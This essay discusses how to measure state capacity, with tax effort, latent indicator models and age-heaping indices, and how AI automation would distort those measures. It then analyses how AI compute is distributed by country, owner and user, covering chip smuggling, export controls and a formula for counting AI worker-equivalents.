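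Tax effort = actual tax ratio / predicted tax ratio

Later versions of this measure go by the name of relative political capacity. For a market economy, the prediction as a percentage of gross national product (GNP) was:

Predicted tax ratio = 11.655 + 0.230T + 0.128E − 0.143A + 0.119M

T is the year, counting 1950 as 1. E is exports as a percentage of output, A is agriculture and M is mining. Exports and mining are easy to tax, so they raise the prediction, while agriculture lowers it.

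A hypothetical country in 1970 has exports at 20 percent of output, agriculture at 30 percent and mining at 5 percent. Its predicted tax ratio is 11.7 + 4.8 + 2.6 − 4.3 + 0.6 = 15.4 percent. If the government collects 20 percent, its tax effort is 20 / 15.4 = 1.30. If it collects 10 percent, its tax effort is 0.65.

The equation explained 58 percent of the variation in tax ratios, and Organski and Kugler attributed the rest to politics. That is a bold assumption, because the rest also includes bad data and any economic factors they left out. Predictions were typically off by about 5 percentage points, so the country that collects 20 percent instead of the predicted 15.4 is not unusual.

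Communist economies needed an adjustment that added about 24 points to their predicted ratio. The sample included only three: China, North Vietnam and North Korea. Fitting the regression with this adjustment made their errors average zero, so a high score for North Vietnam mainly meant that it taxed heavily compared with the other two. The measure could not show whether communist governments as a group were better than others at extracting resources.

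### Vietnam and three other tests

To estimate power, Organski and Kugler multiplied economic output by tax effort and added foreign help:

Power = GNP × (tax effort)^1.75 + foreign aid × (tax effort of the recipient)

The exponent reflects two steps at which a government can lose resources: collecting them and getting them to where it wants them. If both steps were equally hard, the exponent would be 2. Organski and Kugler judged the second to be somewhat easier and chose 1.75. Two countries with a GNP of $10 billion each and tax efforts of 1.30 and 0.65 would score 15.8 and 4.7, a ratio of 3.4 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 if the exponent were 1.

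Judged by output alone, South Vietnam was substantially stronger than the North throughout the war. On the new measure, North Vietnam was far ahead until the United States intervened in force, the two sides were about equal at the height of the American effort, and the South fell behind again as the Americans left. These results fit the stalemate and the South's later collapse. Organski and Kugler concluded that the North won because its political organization could sustain a military effort for a quarter of a century, not because of will, terrain or guerrilla tactics.

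The measure also put Israel level with its main Arab opponents in 1967 and far ahead of them in 1973. For the 1962 war between China and India, it raised China's estimated advantage from a factor of two or three to a factor of between ten and fifty. In Korea, it made the two sides nearly equal in 1951 and 1952, when the war was deadlocked. It did worse for the war's first year, when it rated the North's side much weaker even though the North's army nearly overran the South.

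These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. Organski and Kugler already knew who had won, and they deliberately chose conflicts that older measures would have got wrong. They also chose to multiply the value of American operations in Vietnam by South Vietnam's tax effort, even though American forces fought largely outside Saigon's control. Under that rule, $10 billion of American help to a government with a tax effort of 0.6 counts as $6 billion. The formula also requires the amount of help each side received, which nobody could have known before the war.

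Tax effort may also measure a government's willingness to tax, not only its ability. Organski and Kugler assumed that poor countries have such pressing needs that their governments tax as much as they can. They accepted that this isn't true of rich countries, some of which choose to tax lightly, but made an exception for Israel because it was always preparing for war. By the same reasoning, North Vietnam's high score may have resulted partly from the war it was supposed to explain.

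The restriction to poor countries makes the measure hard to use for the rivalry between the United States and China. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, warn that relative scores are comparable only between countries with similar incomes and economies, such as Britain and Germany. They propose Absolute Political Extraction, which compares each government's tax revenue with the most it could feasibly raise and multiplies the result by a well-being score based on life expectancy. Weighting GDP by this measure puts China roughly level with the United States around 2019, while GDP at purchasing power parity had China overtaking around 2015. But because the measure includes life expectancy, an epidemic would lower a government's score even if its tax revenue stayed the same.

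### Estimating capacity from 21 indicators

Governments do more than collect taxes. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, distinguish three dimensions of state capacity. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, coercive capacity is the ability to keep order and defend the territory, and administrative capacity is the ability to develop policies, deliver services and regulate business.

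Hanson and Sigman collected 21 indicators of state capacity covering 1960 to 2015 and up to 163 countries a year. Some are statistics, such as military spending per person and how often a country holds a census. Others are expert ratings, such as the quality of the bureaucracy. For taxation, they included the composition of revenue as well as the total, because governments need good records to tax incomes, whereas a few officials at a port can tax trade. Rogers and Weller had proposed using the share of tax revenue that comes from income taxes on its own as an indicator of capacity.

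Hanson and Sigman treated capacity as a latent variable, something that nobody observes but that leaves traces in all the indicators. Their model assumes that each indicator follows this equation:

x = c + λy + e

Here x is a country's value on the indicator in a given year and y is the country's unobserved capacity that year. The constant c sets the indicator's baseline, λ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, and e is error. The model estimates all the unknowns together. An indicator that moves closely with the others has much more influence on the score than one that fluctuates by itself.

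In a simplified example, a model estimates a country's capacity from two indicators on the same scale as capacity. The first reads 1.0 and has a typical error of 0.5, and the second reads −0.5 and has a typical error of 1. Each indicator's weight is one divided by its squared error, which gives 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The model also includes a starting assumption that the country is probably near the average of 0, with a weight of 1. The estimate is (4 × 1.0 + 1 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.58, whereas a plain average of the two readings would be 0.25. The estimate's standard deviation, which expresses the remaining uncertainty, is 1/√6 = 0.41. With only the noisier indicator, the estimate would be −0.25 and its standard deviation would be 0.71.

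This improves on CINC, which gives every component the same weight and reports no margin of error. It also handles missing data better, which matters because the median country had only 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year. But the calculation assumes that the indicators' errors are unrelated. If several sets of experts share a bias about a country, the model treats their agreement as independent confirmation and understates the uncertainty.

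Hanson and Sigman tried to estimate the three dimensions separately, but only the version with a single dimension consistently settled on stable results. They infer that the dimensions depend on one another in practice, since taxes pay for police and bureaucrats, who help to collect taxes. That is plausible, but the failure could also mean that the data, especially on coercion, are too poor to tell the dimensions apart. Brambor and Lindvall (2019), in *The Lay of the Land*, found signs that different historical processes shape different elements of state capacity. The single score is therefore a reasonable summary for comparing many countries, but a poor guide to a state that is strong in one respect and weak in another.

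The number of police officers per 1,000 people had a correlation of only 0.03 with the final capacity score. The correlation was 0.26 for the number of soldiers, 0.70 for military spending and 0.81 for the quality of the bureaucracy. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak states may hire more police because they are weak, or that training and technology matter more than numbers. So even before recent AI, counting security personnel was a bad way to estimate state capacity.

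One test compared the score with the results of an earlier experiment, in which economists sent ten letters with undeliverable addresses to each of 159 countries and recorded how many came back and when. Among countries with similar incomes, each additional point of capacity was associated with a return rate 21 percentage points higher and a wait 69 days shorter. Scores span a little over 5 points, so these are large differences. The test is persuasive because few governments make returning foreign letters a political priority, so their return depends mostly on whether officials do their jobs.

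### What a government knows about its people

A government can't tax or conscript people it doesn't know about. Scholars call a society legible when the state has standardized information about its people, land and economy. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer) combines cross-national statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile and finds that this information helps states build the capacity to tax.

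Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, measured something close to this using the mistakes people make about their ages. People who regularly deal with a government need to know their exact age to enroll in school, vote or claim a pension, and have documents that record it. People who rarely deal with one often guess, and tend to choose numbers ending in 0 or 5. In Central Asia in the 1920s, for example, exact ages became important to women only after Soviet authorities required couples to register marriages with proof of age.

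Lee and Zhang used the Myers index, which demographers designed to detect such guessing. If everyone reported their age correctly, about 10 percent of ages would end in each digit. The index is half the sum of the deviations from 10 percent:

Myers index = ½ × Σ |share of ages ending in each digit − 10|

Suppose 25 percent of reported ages end in 0, 19 percent end in 5 and 7 percent end in each of the other eight digits. The deviations from 10 percent are 15, 9 and 8 × 3 = 24, so the index is 48 / 2 = 24. At least 24 percent of people must have given a wrong age. Deaths make 20-year-olds slightly more numerous than 29-year-olds, so a count that begins at 20 gives low digits a larger share. The method corrects for this by repeating the count with ten different starting ages and combining the results.

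Lee and Zhang calculated 250 age-data scores for 84 countries. Switzerland scored 0.15 in its 2000 census and France 0.3 in 2006, while Sierra Leone scored 22 in 2004. Countries with worse age data also registered fewer births. The correlation was −0.72 and weakened only to −0.67 after they removed the effect of national income from the age data, so the measure reflects more than wealth.

Relative to their incomes, China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991 had some of the most accurately recorded ages in the data. In 1994, Rwandan officials helped organize a genocide. A state can use detailed knowledge of its people to provide schools or to find victims, and its legibility score would be the same either way.

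People can also have contact with the state without obeying it. Lee and Zhang give the example of Italians who bribe inspectors and hide income because they cannot ignore the state. For this reason, they call their concept "state presence" and distinguish it from capacity.

Errors in reported ages also have other causes. A census taker who skips a village may invent ages for its inhabitants. *State capacity*, an essay on the political science blog Broadstreet, reports that after the American Civil War, enumerators in the South recorded white people's ages less accurately in counties with larger Black populations. *Age is measured with systematic measurement error in developing country surveys*, by Rosenzweig, found that age rounding varies with respondents' characteristics. A national score can therefore change because a different mix of people answered the survey.

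### Wealth, reputation and results

Hanson and Sigman's state-capacity score has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per capita. Some overlap is unavoidable, because good government helps countries grow rich and is easier to afford once they are. But the overlap makes it hard to know what an index adds to income statistics.

Measures of state capacity can also reflect the type of political regime. Hanson and Sigman deliberately left out of their score what the sociologist Michael Mann called despotic power, the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. They note that Singapore still ranks among the top 25 countries, which suggests that the score is not just a measure of democracy. However, one of its strongest indicators is an expert rating of how fully public officials respect the law. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about concentrated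 power, because officials who promptly carry out a ruler's illegal orders would lower the rating even though they are doing what the ruler wants.

Expert ratings may also follow a country's reputation. Lee and Zhang warn of a halo effect, in which a rater gives a country's institutions a high score because the country is rich. In a critique of the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, the political scientists Kurtz and Schrank argued that experts' opinions of governance track recent economic growth. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions* argues that if indicators built this carefully fail, researchers should reconsider or abandon the whole approach. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, the World Bank researchers who compile the indicators, rejected the charge in *Growth and Governance* (2006).

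Hanson and Sigman's results cannot settle this dispute. Their score correlates at 0.91 with the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, but the two use some of the same sources, so they would correlate even if those sources were biased.

Results such as literacy or infant mortality can serve as evidence of state capacity without relying on expert opinion, but they depend on a government's priorities as well as its ability. If many children are unvaccinated, the government may be unable to vaccinate them or may prefer to spend the money on its army. Hanson and Sigman excluded such indicators from their score for this reason.

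*Measures of state capacity* compared seven common measures and found that they correlate strongly but can lead to completely different statistical conclusions, because they rate some countries very differently. A claim that AI has made a particular state more capable would therefore need support from more than one measure.

### What automation would do to the indicators

Suppose a tax agency has 10,000 employees and collects 16 percent of GDP, as much as the structure of its country's economy predicts. It then introduces software that matches bank records with tax returns, halves its staff and collects 18 percent. An index based on the number of officials would fall by half, while tax effort, the ratio of actual to predicted collection, would rise from 1.00 to 1.13. If every comparable country did the same, the predicted share would also rise to 18 percent and tax effort would return to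 1.00, even though all these governments had become more capable. If the government instead used the software to cut tax rates and still collect 16 percent, neither its tax ratio nor its tax effort would rise.

| Indicator | Likely change if AI makes a state more capable |
|---|---|
| Officials or police per 1,000 people | Falls if software replaces staff |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | Rises only if the government chooses to collect more |
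| Tax effort | Stays the same if comparable countries gain equally |
| Expert ratings | Rise once experts notice, but may also rise in an economic boom |
| Census frequency | Falls if linked records replace the census |
| Errors in reported ages | Barely change where they are already near zero |

Staff counts fare worst. The Broadstreet essay describes studies that used them, counting local officials in Mexico in the 1930s, colonial India in the 1920s and the American South in 1880. That was sensible when the state could reach a village only by sending someone there. Hanson and Sigman's score has less of this problem because the number of police hardly affects it. But their model holds each indicator's relationship with capacity fixed from 1960 to 2015. If automation changes that relationship, scores based on new data will be wrong until someone re-estimates the model.

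For taxation, a better indicator would be the share of legally owed tax that a government collects, along with the number of staff it needs to collect it. Cutting tax rates would not lower that share. Surveillance is harder to measure because police activity can fall when it works. If people stop protesting because they expect cameras to identify them, the police make fewer arrests. An analyst would have to measure how quickly the authorities can identify and find a given person, which few governments would disclose.

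Automated systems also depend on the records officials feed into them. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) distinguishes what the Chinese state can learn through its data-collection system from the distortions officials introduce when they report to their superiors. Software that reads payments or camera images directly could bypass those officials, but software that summarizes their reports would pass on the same distortions more quickly.

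The standard data sets end too early to show any of this. In November 2025, *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, a catalog entry from the Swedish research institute QoG, still listed scores only up to 2015. The data in Fisunoglu and Kang's *Relative political capacity* (2023) end in 2018. QoG's *O'Reilly & Murphy's State Capacity Index* describes a series that runs from 1789 to 2021.

Comparing governments that use AI with those that don't would exaggerate AI's effect on state capacity, because capable governments adopt technology more readily. Hanson and Sigman found that, among countries with similar incomes, each additional point of state capacity was associated with a score 0.11 higher on the United Nations' index of electronic government, about half a standard deviation. A fairer test would follow tax offices or districts within one country that received the same AI system at different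 times.

Colonial Mexico is a historical example of such a test. The Spanish Crown often left local elites to govern because it could not see what districts produced. Then miners adopted the patio process, which used mercury to refine silver. The Crown controlled the mercury supply, so its officials could estimate how much silver a mine had produced from how much mercury it bought. *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (2024) argues that better information of this kind lets a ruler monitor local intermediaries and makes it more attractive to replace them with direct agents. The paper reports that direct rule increased more in the mining districts than elsewhere after the new process arrived, and that the Crown later invested more in gathering information there.

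In Mexico, the Crown gained capacity at the expense of the local elites who had governed for it, so power became more concentrated inside the state as the state grew more capable. Information does not always strengthen the center in this way. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the land survey that France began under Napoleon and argues that, in unstable political conditions, such investments may affect revenue only locally. Which pattern AI follows may therefore depend on whether the central government is stable enough to act on what it learns.

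## Compute by location, owner and user

Like the Spanish Crown's mercury, AI chips come from only a few suppliers, so outsiders can use deliveries to estimate how much AI capacity exists and roughly who has it. Epoch AI, a research organization, has published separate estimates of where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them. These estimates show very different levels of concentration. AI compute is about as concentrated by country as if two countries each held half, and by owner as if eight owners held equal shares. It is even less concentrated by user.

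### How analysts count chips

The counts begin with sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the largest designers of AI chips, which account for the large majority of world capacity. When a designer does not publish the number sold, Epoch estimates it by dividing revenue by average price. If a designer earned $30 billion from a chip that cost buyers about $30,000, it sold about a million. A price estimate that is 10 percent too low makes the count 11 percent too high.

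Epoch AI assigns chips to owners largely from company filings and analysts' estimates. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch checks these estimates against each company's total investment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Keeping that figure for 2025 would have implied that Meta was spending a falling share of its investment on Nvidia chips during an AI expansion, so Epoch raised it to about 13 percent. The adjustment is sensible, but the split between companies depends on more guesswork than the world total does.

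Customs records help show where AI chips go. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's work, states that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so analysts can trace them from there. Ordinary trade categories are too broad for tracking AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses imports of processors and controllers as a proxy, but this category, worth $304 billion in 2023, includes many chips unrelated to AI. Its five largest importers together took 60.5 percent, less than Epoch's estimate of the American share of AI compute alone. Parts also cross borders before the finished chips do. *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, 2026) reports that South Korea sends a growing share of its chip exports to Taiwan, where its memory goes into AI chips.

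For users, the best evidence of computing capacity is electrical power. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From these figures and assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. Computing capacity per gigawatt rose by more than three-quarters over the two years as OpenAI moved to newer chips. An analyst who applied the 2023 ratio to 2025 would have estimated the equivalent of only about 1 million H100s.

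### What an H100-equivalent hides

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents using each chip's highest rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. 何 reported that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of its compute measured this way, which implies that the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

A chip's rating doesn't reflect how quickly it can fetch data from memory or exchange data with other chips, and these speeds often limit how fast AI models run. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's rated compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Measuring that capacity in H100-equivalents would have missed much of its growth.

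The size of one country's lead also depends on the task. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organization, compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with its older H200. For running finished models, the two were nearly equal on many tasks, but Blackwells were up to five times better on the tasks that suited them best. For training new models, their advantage was about 1.5-fold. A country limited to H200s could therefore nearly match a country with Blackwells on some tasks and be far behind on others.

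Ratings are least reliable for comparing chips from different makers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, measured by rated speed. Yet Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that China's top developers still rely primarily on Nvidia chips. Both can be true if Huawei's ratings overstate how useful its chips are, or if the developers rent Nvidia chips abroad.

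### Three distributions

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The squares of these shares add up to 0.528. The other 18 percent adds at most 0.016 if no third country holds more than China, so the effective number of countries is between 1.8 and 1.9. The distribution is becoming more concentrated, as the United States received 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. That share alone implies an effective number of no more than 1.6.

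By owner, the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Meta had 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which is about 12 percent. That leaves 34 percent for the other three. Dividing it in proportion to their estimated purchases from Nvidia gives the following shares:

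| Owner | Share of world compute | Square of share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 0.063 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 0.036 |
| Meta | 12% | 0.014 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.006 |
| Oracle | 7% | 0.005 |
| xAI | 3% | 0.001 |
| All others | 26% | Close to 0 if widely spread |

The squared shares add up to 0.125, which gives an effective number of 8.0. The split understates Amazon's share because Amazon also designs its own chips. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle held equal shares, the effective number would be 8.6, so the result doesn't depend much on the split. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the five hyperscalers.

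Meta holds about 12 of the 71 percentage points, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold at most about 59 percent of the world's AI compute. The share that Stead and Hobbs reported for the three, over two-thirds, is therefore too high.

Epoch has estimates of the compute used by five frontier developers at the end of 2025, covering research, training and running finished models. The shares below assume that the chips in operation were equivalent to 16 million H100s.

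| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The ranges are too wide to establish whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. Anthropic's range also overlaps with OpenAI's, but Epoch considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. Both can be true if some of the uncertainty, such as how much compute a gigawatt supports, affects both estimates in the same direction.

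The five developers' combined share of running chips depends on how long buyers take to install them. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers used 38 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second.

Nobody knows how the rest is split, so the effective number of users can only be given as a range. If no other user was larger than SpaceXAI, that number was between 12 and 31. It could be below 12 if the systems that choose posts and advertisements at Google and Meta count as separate users, because some may be larger than SpaceXAI.

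### Why the same chips give different answers

Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, belongs to SpaceX, which agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. The agreement moves these chips from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's when analysts count by user, but it does not change the totals by owner or country. Based on the end-2025 estimates, it would cut the compute SpaceXAI uses by about half and raise Anthropic's by a quarter.

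The gap between two countries and eight owners arises almost entirely because the owner table counts six American companies separately. If those companies acted as one, the effective number of owners would fall from 8.0 to 1.8, about the same as the number of countries. Whether they could act as one depends on how much authority the American government has over them and how far it chooses to use it, which chip counts cannot measure.

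Users are more dispersed than owners because hyperscalers rent out much of their compute and use a lot of the rest for other purposes. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include DeepMind's competitors. It can also be unclear who the user is. When a Microsoft customer runs an OpenAI model on Microsoft's chips, OpenAI earns some of the revenue but does not control the chips. Counting this compute as OpenAI's would raise the company's total by about 25 percent.

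Location matters most for questions about governments, since the state where a data center stands can inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity. The state where the owner has its headquarters may also have influence. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which covers 47 countries and territories, links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but finds only one position located in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, while Vietnamese firms hold one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither location nor ownership alone establishes government control.

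Ownership is the better measure for questions about prices, profits and who can refuse service. Use matters most for who can train the next leading model or run the most AI agents, so it is most relevant to the concern that a small group could gain extreme power through AI. Use is also the hardest to estimate. A regulator who relied on ownership alone would overlook OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use.

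Use could also become concentrated quickly. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. If they split that 80 percent evenly, the effective number of users would be about three. Epoch doubts that the world could keep tripling its compute for five years without dramatic economic changes, but even two years of such growth would make the user estimates for 2025 badly out of date.

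### Chips that the totals miss

Epoch's ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by how much each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

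The range is wide mostly because the detection rate is so uncertain. Epoch places it between 10 and 80 percent. Two cases also account for about 89 percent of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion in chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, though the missing chips may not all be in China.

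Trade data offer a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the gap as a sign of smuggling, although trade records can also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) contains a newer allegation that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the prices in the two large cases, that would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's median, but the $10 billion may include chips shipped in 2026.

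Smuggling affects China's share of compute much more than it affects overall concentration. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips raises its share of the world total from about 6 percent to 9 percent, or to 14 percent at the top of the range. Smuggling may help explain why Epoch's estimate for China by location is about twice its estimate by owner, although the two also cover different periods. Even if China held 14 percent and the United States 72 percent, the effective number of countries would be below 1.9.

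None of these figures include the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* cautions that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. American rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, changed them. Data centers now need a license to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those for American-owned users. BIS (2026) presented the rule as closing a way around the controls on physical shipments, so the American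 government considers location a poor guide to who benefits from a chip.

Undisclosed data centers are the hardest to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its infrastructure. Undisclosed data centers are less of a problem for totals based on sales, which include a chip even if nobody knows where it is. Epoch's world total would include the Nvidia chips in a secret military data center, but would assign them to the wrong owner or country.

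### Control that shares do not show

Taiwan accounts for little of the world's compute by location, owner or user, yet almost every advanced AI chip depends on its factories. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington policy organization, cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei at most 160,000. The American figure must refer to chips that American companies design, since Taiwanese plants package nearly all of them. If those plants stopped, American companies would keep the chips they had but could hardly add to them. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by December, and even a one-year interruption would have a large effect.

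*Epoch AI's AI chip components documentation* notes that chip counts do not show whether the processor, the memory or the packaging limits production. Memory is a particular problem for Huawei. Epoch expects the company to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modeled a disruption in Taiwan and a broader separation of the two economies. The resulting ratio is much closer than a share of chips to the relations of dependence that Adams had in mind. But it could be the same whether a shock did mild or enormous damage to both countries, and it does not show who could cause the shock. China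 has some leverage of its own. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and about 90 percent of the rare earths they need.

The American government can change the distribution of compute by changing its rules, which it both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number that go to American customers. If Americans bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, which would increase the Chinese stock implied by Epoch's ownership figures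 by about 40 percent. Ten months later, BIS restricted remote access. Because the American government can decide how much compute China receives, it has more power over China than its own 72 percent share suggests.

Cloud contracts create similar dependence between companies. Anthropic rents compute from Google, Amazon, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and all of them except CoreWeave also develop rival models. Any of them could decline to renew, but Anthropic has other suppliers, and they have reason to keep a customer that agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. How much leverage each side has depends on the length of the contracts and the spare capacity on the market, and most contract terms are private.

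### How well compute predicts AI capability

Supporters of compute as the main indicator argue that leading AI systems depend on scale. Feith writes that developers need vast amounts of compute to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy the results. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch called compute the most important input to winning the AI race at a congressional hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Compute also has a practical advantage over talent or ideas, because analysts can count it.

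The strongest evidence against this view is the small gap between American and Chinese models. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's compute. Compute that triples every year takes 21 months to grow sevenfold. If compute alone determined capability, China's best models would be 21 months behind, more than twice the reported gap.

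Rented compute cannot account for all of the difference. A nine-month lag would match the countries' compute only if Chinese developers had access to about 32 percent of the world total, which is more than all the compute outside the United States.

But national totals exaggerate the gap between individual developers. American compute is split among several leading laboratories and many other uses, and OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were slightly less than China's estimated total including smuggled chips. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled every year. At that rate, a Chinese developer with a third of its country's compute would be about nine months behind OpenAI in compute. Epoch's user estimates don't cover Chinese developers, so they don't show whether any company has that much. The national comparison is therefore weaker evidence against compute as a measure than it appears.

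Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. The committee was arguing for tighter restrictions, so it had reason to emphasize this. If the finding is right, it only partly undermines the case for measuring compute. Distillation lets a developer with fewer chips stay close behind, but someone with more chips still has to train the stronger model first.

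Others question whether the best model is the right thing to measure. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute determined everything, but argues that China is putting more effort into making models efficient and getting people to use AI. An economy that uses slightly weaker AI widely might gain more than one that leaves better AI in the laboratory.

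Comparing American developers provides a small test of whether compute tracks capability, without national differences. By Epoch's median estimates, DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, though the ranges overlap enough that it may not have had more. In May 2026, Epoch judged that DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in coding with AI agents. Coding is only one ability, but this comparison doesn't support using small differences in compute to rank developers.

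Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described how the American government and AI companies moved in November 2026 to restrict smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Because the restrictions came together, if the gap widens, analysts will struggle to tell whether the cause was a shortage of chips or reduced distillation from American models.

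Compute is a better guide to how much AI an actor can run than to how good its models are. Anyone can copy a published model, but running each copy requires chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-made chips in data centers around the world already run Chinese models. The Chinese developers gain users, while the data center owners earn the rental income and can stop running the models.

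## Automated labor as a component

Each running copy of a model can do some of the work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, so a country or company with enough chips could have a large workforce without a large population. National indices don't count such a workforce directly. Three of CINC's six indicators count people, because states have needed people to farm, build, fight and collect taxes. Beckley's proxy gives a country a lower score for having more people at the same GDP, because people also need food, schools and police. AI systems need only chips and electricity, and both measures would capture their labor indirectly, through energy use or GDP.

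If AI did much of a country's work, an analyst could replace the headcount with worker-equivalents, the number of people needed to do the same work. For now, this measure would mostly cover computer work, so a high count would not show that AI could harvest crops or defend a border.

### A formula for worker-equivalents

W = (C / c) × q / n

Here C is the compute available each day for running models, c is the compute a model uses per task, q is the share of tasks it completes acceptably, and n is the number of such tasks a person completes in a day. If a company has enough compute for 1 million task attempts a day, the model completes 40 percent of them acceptably, and a person completes eight a day, the company has 1,000,000 × 0.40 / 8 = 50,000 worker-equivalents.

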